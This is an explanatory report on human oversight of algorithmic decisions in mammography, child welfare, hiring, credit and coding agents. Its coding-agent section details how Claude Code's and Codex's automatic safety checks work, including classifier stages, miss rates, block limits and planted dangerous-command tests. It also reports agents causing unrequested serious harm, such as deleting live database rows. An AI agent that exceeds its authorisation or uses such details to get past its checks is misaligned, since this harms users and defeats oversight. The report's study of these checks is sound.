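Malpractice law does not yet give radiologists clear guidance on AI, because it generally judges doctors by their profession's customary practice, and there is no settled custom for using AI. Sánchez argues that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a correct one. An opinion article that Sánchez cites reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has already received some in which AI may have played a part. The article advises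 doctors to record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation, other than the fact that the system made it.

A screening programme could also record the score, the software version, the cut-off in use, and the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the software's marks. MASAI's procedure has a natural point for recording the earlier opinion, although the radiologist has already seen the score by then. These records would help an investigator tell whether the radiologist read the scan carelessly or the cut-off was too high.

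If software cleared scans without a radiologist, the clinic using it and the company making it would have to explain any missed case, because there would be no reader to ask. Software already works without a specialist in detecting diabetic eye disease, where Sánchez describes an autonomous system that met its targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist checking its results. MASAI is not evidence that mammography is ready for such a system, because its results depended on a radiologist reading every scan.

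Even when one radiologist reads a scan, a programme cannot quickly find out what a second would have caught. If a programme the size of MASAI's AI group sent a random 2% of its single-read scans to another radiologist, that would add about 1,000 readings, or less than 2% of the workload. At 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, only one or two women in the sample would later develop one, and the second reader might miss those as well. To learn more without waiting two years for the interval cancers, the programme would need many more second readings, which would take up some of the time that the software had saved.

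## Staff who can overrule a score: child welfare, hiring and lending

The radiologists who followed wrong ratings had only the image to go on, but people who make decisions about families, job applicants or borrowers often know things that a score leaves out. Organisations that use scores usually let staff overrule them in the hope of catching mistakes. Two studies of whether this works had different results. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania corrected many scores that were too low, while recruiters and bankers in Germany and Italy did not stop a discriminatory program from influencing whom they chose.

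### The score fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" each report, which means sending an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but the screener has discretion over the rest.

In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. It used county records to estimate how likely each child was to be the subject of another report and how likely a court was to remove the child from home. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. (Removal is a court's decision,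 so the tool's outcome labels were partly decision labels.)

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, for example for a family's past contact with child welfare services, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. Showing screeners wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical, but the fault allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores that screeners saw with those the tool should have shown.

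Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the others. If screeners had followed only the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the reports whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others. The investigators did not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced them directly.

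The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, which suggests that they recognised some mistakes. However, a longer analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found only 41 wrongly flagged reports. Screeners seemed to investigate these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but both would make sense if some screeners accepted a wrong flag to avoid asking a supervisor.

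The errors also followed a pattern. A query that wrongly returns zero changes a score only if the family has something on record, so the scores that were too low probably belonged to families with more history. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from other data which scores would be wrong. Even among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low. The screeners may therefore have been responding to unusually serious cases without noticing anything wrong with the score, but either way they were not relying on the score alone.

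Besides the score, screeners had the caller's account and the family's records in the county's database, which were correct. A screener who saw a low score next to a long history of earlier reports had a reason to doubt the score. Many screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Reasons might have exposed the fault, or they might have persuaded screeners that they did not need to open the records.

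### Whether overrides reduced racial disparities

Before the tool was in use, screeners investigated reports about Black children more often than reports about white children. Three analyses examine what happened to this gap, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Analysis | Screeners before the tool | Screeners with the tool | Tool deciding alone (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
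| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

The first row comes from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), in which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated an earlier study after the county sent them better data. They conclude that screeners reduced the tool's disparities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because under their hypothetical version of it, 58% of all children would have been investigated, many more than under the screeners. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same, and the tool's disparity was still larger than the screeners'.

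The better data reversed another result. In the original study, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners who used it (51.0% to 46.5%). In the new one, it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show which was more accurate. They also object to the measure, because it counts screeners as wrong when they fail to predict the events the tool was built to predict, and predicting those events is not the screeners' job.

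Both analyses found that screeners avoided much of the disparity the tool would have produced alone, but neither found that the tool changed the existing disparity much. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool came into use. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, but their data cover a much longer period than the other studies'.

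The gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among the reports with the highest scores, most of which required a screener to get approval before overruling the tool. The narrowing lasted in this group, but across all reports the gap widened again in later years. The approval rule may therefore have led screeners to accept some wrong flags, as the 41 cases suggest, while also preventing them from treating Black and white families with similar scores differently. A county that removed the rule to encourage overrides might bring back some of that difference in treatment.

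### Randomised trials of similar tools

Comparisons over time cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another US county of a tool that also scored the risk of removal from 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could look at the score for a randomly selected group of the 4,681 families, and did so in at least 73% of decisions.

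When the teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though the teams investigated the same share of families overall. They also investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from the teams' discussions and suggest that the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had recently changed. The improvement came mainly from complicated reports, including those the workers said they were unsure about.

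The trial is less informative about race because only 4% of the children were Black. Teams with the score investigated fewer of the low-scoring Black children, with no clear increase in harm. Differences in harm between groups also halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant.

In Northampton County, the score had a more direct effect. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors a risk score for a random subset of 4,752 reports. When supervisors had the score, they gave the highest-risk children more services and placed more of them in foster care, while their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Fewer new reports followed, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Together, the trials suggest that a score can help staff who remain free to ignore it, whether it changes which cases they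 act on or only what they discuss.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would overrule an AI adviser that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-stage experiment.

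1. In February 2023, 528 people in Germany and Italy acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money that grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
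3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one.

The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, so the professionals could see when an applicant had lost points for being a woman.

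The professionals were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women over men with similar characteristics. With the fair model, this preference disappeared, and with the generic model, they favoured men instead. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, which came partly from the professionals' own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

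Oversight therefore probably reduced the discrimination but did not remove it. When the model clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. A generic model deciding alone would presumably have favoured men much more consistently. But the professionals ignored the fair model's advice just as often, so they were not singling out discriminatory advice for rejection.

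Participants' overrides partly followed their own preferences. Before the task, the researchers asked them which kinds of applicant they favoured. These answers predicted their choices equally well whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. In later interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation better than software could, but they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule it.

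In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight "may even perpetuate" discrimination. The professionals did keep discriminating by nationality, even when the fair model ignored it. But the experiment did not compare their choices with those of a model acting alone, so it does not show that adding a person makes a discriminatory system worse.

### Why the screeners caught more

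The main difference is that the screeners had information the tool lacked. The researchers deliberately limited the professionals and the generic model to the same six facts about each applicant. The professionals could disagree with how the model weighed those facts, but they could not discover that it had a fact wrong. A recruiter who has met an applicant or called a former employer knows more, so the experiment may understate what recruiters could correct at work.

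The screeners could also take time to look at a family's records, whereas the professionals had no records to look at, so more time would only have let them think longer.

The professionals and the screeners also had different incentives. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more money, but they earned nothing for treating applicants equally. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (91% against 85% for hiring, and 92% against 85% for lending), so following their discriminatory advice could earn the professionals more. For the screeners, catching a score that was too low was part of their ordinary job, because it could mean reaching a child in danger. But overruling a flag took extra effort and left the screener responsible if something happened to the child.

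A missing history shows up in a single case, because the low score does not fit the file, but discrimination usually shows up only across many decisions. Suppose an adviser raises the share of men chosen from 50% to 55% when a man and a woman are equally qualified. A recruiter who makes 12 such choices will pick an average of 6.6 men instead of 6, and could defend every choice. An auditor would need nearly 800 choices to have an 80% chance of telling the difference from luck.

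The screeners were no better placed to notice this second kind of error. Before the tool arrived, they investigated Black families about 6 percentage points more often than white families with the same score and similar reports. A person who reviews one case at a time can check its facts but can't detect such a disparity, so someone else has to compare decisions across many cases.

### When people and AI do better together

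Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

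An organisation that gives its staff an AI adviser may get better decisions than before but worse ones than the AI would have made alone. It may also not know whether the advised staff or the AI alone would do better, as the reversal in Allegheny's accuracy figures shows.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment fits the pattern. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice, but those who had it earned no more than those who didn't. The AI's advantage may be smaller than it appears, though, because the models were trained on results from the same applicants the professionals were choosing among.

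Evidence since 2024 comes closer to real work but does not settle whether workers with a score do better than the algorithm alone. Neither of the randomised trials in child protection let an algorithm decide alone, which in Grimon and Mills' county would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better. They think this agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues, because the workers had information the algorithm lacked and understood what its score was based on. The teams may also have benefited from discussing each family as a group. A professional choosing between two rows of graded facts had none of these advantages.

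### What a record of overrides can show

The Allegheny study was possible because the county had recorded the scores its screeners saw. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault afterwards, so if the county had kept only the screeners' decisions, nobody could have worked out which wrong scores they had overruled. The record needs to include the displayed score, the version of the tool and the data it used, because the correct score, recalculated later, may be quite different from the one the screeners saw.

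With such a record, an organisation can see which scores its staff overrule most often, which may point to a fault in the tool. It can also compare staff with each other. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 29 screeners and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from one screener to another after the tool was introduced.

A record of overrides is much less useful for judging whether they were right. When a screener investigates a family despite a low score, the investigator finds out whether the child needed help. When a screener overrules a high score and sends nobody, the county learns what happened only if someone reports the family again. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects overrides of high scores much more than overrides of low ones. For the same reason, the strongest evidence in Allegheny was about scores that were too low.

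Suppose a county flags 1,000 reports and its screeners send 660 of them for investigation, which finds that 198 of those families, or 30%, need services. If the screeners chose which flags to overrule at random, about 102 of the other 340 families need services too. If they overruled flags only for families that didn't need services, none of the 340 do. The county's records would be the same in both cases. The county could find out which is true by investigating a random tenth of the 340. Those 34 investigations would find about ten families in need in the first case and none in the second. But investigations are intrusive, and the county would be ordering ones its own staff considered unnecessary.

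As a substitute measure, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a decision not to investigate as a mistake if a child from that report entered foster care within six months. After the tool came into use, such mistakes fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports about white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports about Black children. This measure misses any harm that nobody reported. It also depends on who gets reported, so if neighbours and teachers watch some families more closely than others, mistakes about those families will come to light more often.

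The hospital records that Grimon and Mills used are better in this respect, because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated the family. They also have gaps, since much neglect never puts a child in hospital. Employers usually have less information, because they do not see how the people they rejected would have done the job. The Joint Research Centre could calculate what each choice was worth only because all its applicants had done the work before anyone chose between them.

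Missing outcomes also make it hard for staff to improve. Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after their decisions, whether or not they had sent an investigator. The county could have told them the results of investigations, but that would have taught them more about needless investigations than about the cases where they should have sent an investigator and did not.

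## Coding agents: asking the user for approval or checking automatically

Allegheny's screeners considered one family at a time and could read its records before overruling a score. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer may get dozens or even hundreds of approval requests a day. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added software to their agents, Claude Code and Codex, to answer most of these requests in the programmer's place.

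### Permission prompts and habitual approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automatic check in March 2026, describes the earlier default settings, under which Claude Code asked for the user's approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). In theory, this gave the user complete control.

Users approve nearly every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, while Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén was ambiguous for the same reason.

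By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all approval prompts switched off. These users had already given up careful review, so the automatic check did not replace it.

### How Claude Code's check decides

Claude Code calls the new arrangement auto mode and the old one Manual mode. In auto mode, an action usually goes through these steps:

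1. Claude Code applies any rule the user has written that allows or forbids the action. It sets aside the broadest "allow" rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without further review.
3. It sends most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, to a second language model, the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its own proposal.
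4. The classifier compares the action with a list of harmful kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The list of harmful actions includes mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outsiders. Under the strict rules about the user's intent, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) may not delete the copies on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local ones. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can lift such a block only by naming the specific action and what makes it dangerous.

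On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, including Pro, Max and Team. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists the exceptions, including automated runs and organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

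*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes a substitute that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. It was a consulting system, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Claude Code instead mostly blocks sensitive actions and lets the agent look for another route, so the user may never hear about them. In an automated run with nobody to ask, a blocked action doesn't happen, and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

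### Automatic review in Codex

Codex relies more on confinement. It works in a sandbox, where it can edit the project's files but normally cannot use the network, and it needs approval only to go beyond those limits. Its automatic check, Auto-review, sends such requests to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

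Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, which is one interruption for every 240 under manual approval.

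Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The request then goes back to the reviewing agent, which considers the user's approval but can still refuse some kinds of action.

In OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer, and Auto-review was an option. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July. Cursor, another coding tool, has a mode with a similar check, and Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode led to any interruption.

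### The planted command

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then tested its automatic check on the same commands.

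| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic published the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the others follow from them.)

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the check alone. To catch those six, a person would have had to review every prompt in every session.

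The testers also tended to miss what the check missed, so they helped least where the check failed. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's refusal rate stayed level. Habit is the more likely explanation for the testers' decline, though people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

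This limits what an organisation could gain by asking users only about doubtful cases. The classifier has two stages: a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage that reconsiders what the filter flags. In earlier tests reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

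At those rates, if an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones, the two stages will disagree about roughly 810 of the harmless actions and ten of the dangerous ones. If Claude Code sent all of these to a user as inattentive as the average tester, the user would get about 820 extra prompts and refuse one or two of the ten dangerous actions. Someone who saw only three prompts in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's example, might read them much more carefully, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

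### Applying rules and copying clicks

Anthropic could have built its check as an imitating system by training a model on users' past answers to approval prompts. If that model had reproduced the testers' clicks, it would have approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. If it had instead given the most likely answer each time, it might have approved all of them, since most testers said yes even at the start of a session. On ordinary prompts, a program that approved every command would match users' answers 97% of the time without blocking anything.

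Goldberg's formulas did better than the clinicians because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency. But a model of the typical answer to permission prompts would leave out the occasional refusal, which is the valuable part of the record. It would keep the habit of approving, as the copy at St George's kept the staff's shared prejudice. The machine's own proposals would also contaminate the log, as they did the insurer's.

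Claude Code's classifier instead checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it, so it can block an action that nearly every user would approve. It applies the same rules to the hundredth command as to the first. Users can also print the rules and change many of them, which nobody could do with the testers' habits, and OpenAI publishes the policy for its reviewing agent.

However, a language model still has to interpret the rules and infer from a few messages what the user authorised, which is similar to inferring the wishes of a patient who left no instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

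Human decisions also affect how the companies test their checks. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable test of how often the check gets in the way, but it counts a refusal as a fault even if the user should have refused too. They tested safety separately on invented cases, and Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

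### What Anthropic's figures leave out

Anthropic sells the product and paid for the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, and they may have been more careless than a programmer with months of work at risk. The mammography experiment with false ratings had the same weakness. But Anthropic's testers did not know which part of their work mattered to the experiment, so their behaviour was somewhat more natural.

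The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The best available figure for needless blocks is the 0.4% from the earlier test of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a check that blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones will stop about nine dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones in every 10,000, so about four out of five blocks would be mistakes. This may be acceptable, because a needless block usually just makes the agent try once more, while a needless prompt interrupts a person.

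Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action that caused it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a company's live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, sessions with manual approval will include more opportunities for serious damage, whichever method is safer. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurred in either mode overall.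 A model did the grading, so the results depend on how well it could tell what users had wanted.

### Tests by outsiders

In one of the outside tests Anthropic commissioned, the British company Apollo Research tried the check on deliberately hostile cases. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent academic study, stress-tested auto mode soon after its launch, using requests that left the target or the scope unclear.

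A later test from Singapore Management University was less favorable to auto mode than Anthropic's own. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent legitimate programming requests that could end in harm, such as lost data or a leaked password. On a set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On a second set of 102 tasks, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions of the second set's tasks.

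On the larger set, the agent also completed fewer tasks safely in auto mode (44.0%) than when nothing reviewed its actions (57.4%).

Wu and colleagues did not use Anthropic's models for the agent or the classifier, so their figures do not measure the product as customers run it. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent. But the results are a useful check on the 89% figure, because many of the hazards in Wu and colleagues' tasks were less obvious than the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, which anyone who read them would have recognized as dangerous.

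Wu and colleagues' own system runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed and then decides whether to keep the result. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system and kept the same models, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second. The same command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, so a person or program that reviews only the command may apply the right rule and still get the wrong answer. The system cannot undo a message that has already left the computer, so Wu and colleagues switched off network access.

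### From approving to watching

Before the default changed, some users had already stopped approving every step. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

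Experienced users therefore seem to have replaced approval with monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt when something looks unusual. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), gives a simpler explanation for part of the change. Manual approval was the default, so users who wanted the agent to be more independent had to change the settings, and people do that as they get to know a product.

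Monitoring works only while someone is watching. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The Nuro engineer who built the early substitute now runs three or four sessions at the same time, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when nobody was likely to interrupt a mistake.

Users pay much more attention when they are asked to approve a plan than a single action. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts editing, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The option to reject a plan reads "No, keep planning", and a user may choose it because they want a simpler design rather than because they spotted a danger. But rejecting a plan for any reason requires an opinion about it, and the testers' approvals suggest that people often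 approve single commands without forming one.

So what users are asked to approve probably matters, but the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of how often they are asked. A user sees one plan for a task that might produce dozens of prompts. A plan is also written for a person to discuss, unlike a command, which is written for a computer to run.

Claude Code now offers to begin in auto mode once the user accepts a plan, so the user decides what the agent should do and an automatic check reviews the actions it takes to do it. Users can also restore approval prompts for particular actions. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he didn't want the agent to speak for him. If prompts appeared only for important actions like this, users would see few enough to read them.

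### Responsibility without a click

When a user approves a harmful command in Manual mode, the record shows their approval, but in auto mode it may show only that a classifier did not block the command. The products' documentation still leaves much of the responsibility with the user. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations, and it recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI also says that Auto-review can make mistakes and does not guarantee security.

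Kunsman accepts this, telling Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for an engineer who understands the system he is changing and decides each time whether to trust the check, but less so for a new user whose first session starts in auto mode because Anthropic made it the default. Claude Code displays a notice, but the user may not know which of the agent's actions count as sensitive.

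Anthropic also makes choices that affect every user. It wrote the default rules, accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer needless blocks, and set the limits of three and 20 blocks, which users cannot change. If the check allows an action that its rules forbid, Anthropic is best placed to explain why, just as the people who run a screening programme have to explain its cut-off. The user can explain what they asked for, and an employer can explain why the agent had access to a live database.

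The old prompts made it easier for a company to avoid these questions by pointing to the user's approval, even though most people in the experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. In Elish's terms, such a user was in the moral crumple zone. When no user has approved the command, investigators have more reason to look at the rules and at whoever set them.

To do so, they need to know what the check allowed as well as what it blocked. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but that list leaves out any harmful action the check allowed. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, which is more useful. As with Allegheny's tool, the record should also include the software version, because Anthropic has added blocking rules in several updates since the launch.

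## What the law counts as a human decision: the SCHUFA credit score ruling

EU law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so whether a decision about a loan, job or benefit is legal can depend on whether a person made it or only approved what software had decided. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can itself count as a decision made by a machine alone, even if a bank officially decides afterwards. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret the restriction.

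### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay what they owe. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

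SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not reveal which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

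SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed that only the lender had made a decision. If that was right, nobody could explain the refusal to the applicant, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### Why a score can be a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

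The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats this right as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody complains. The court took the conditions for applying it in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court considered the term broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
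2. The decision must be solely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a score that is too low leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

The score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The second step matters most for consulting systems. The judges examined the score separately from the loan, so they did not need to know whether a bank employee had read OQ's application, because a person's involvement after the score is produced does not make the score less automated.

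The judges also wanted to close the legal gap that had left OQ without an explanation. If only the lender's act counted as a decision, the scoring agency would owe her no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 now binds the agency as well as the lender.

The CJEU did not find that OQ's score was wrong or that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring, which that court seriously doubted. The CJEU also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

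A percentage alone would not show whether a bank draws strongly on the score. Suppose two banks each receive 200 applications with low scores and refuse 196 of them. Employees at the first bank check payslips and existing debts and nearly always conclude that the score was right. Employees at the second just click "refuse". The second bank plainly draws strongly on the score. Whether the first does depends on what its employees would have decided without it, and the bank could show this only if it had recorded their opinions before they saw the score.

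The ruling's reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* summarises an opinion that Hamburg's data protection commissioner published on the day of the ruling. The commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people, and advised that the people who make the final decision need expertise and enough time to question the machine's proposals.

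### What a refused customer can find out

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that the agency broke the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

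The CJEU answered that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. According to datenschutz notizen, which quotes the judgment, the explanation must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of three months.

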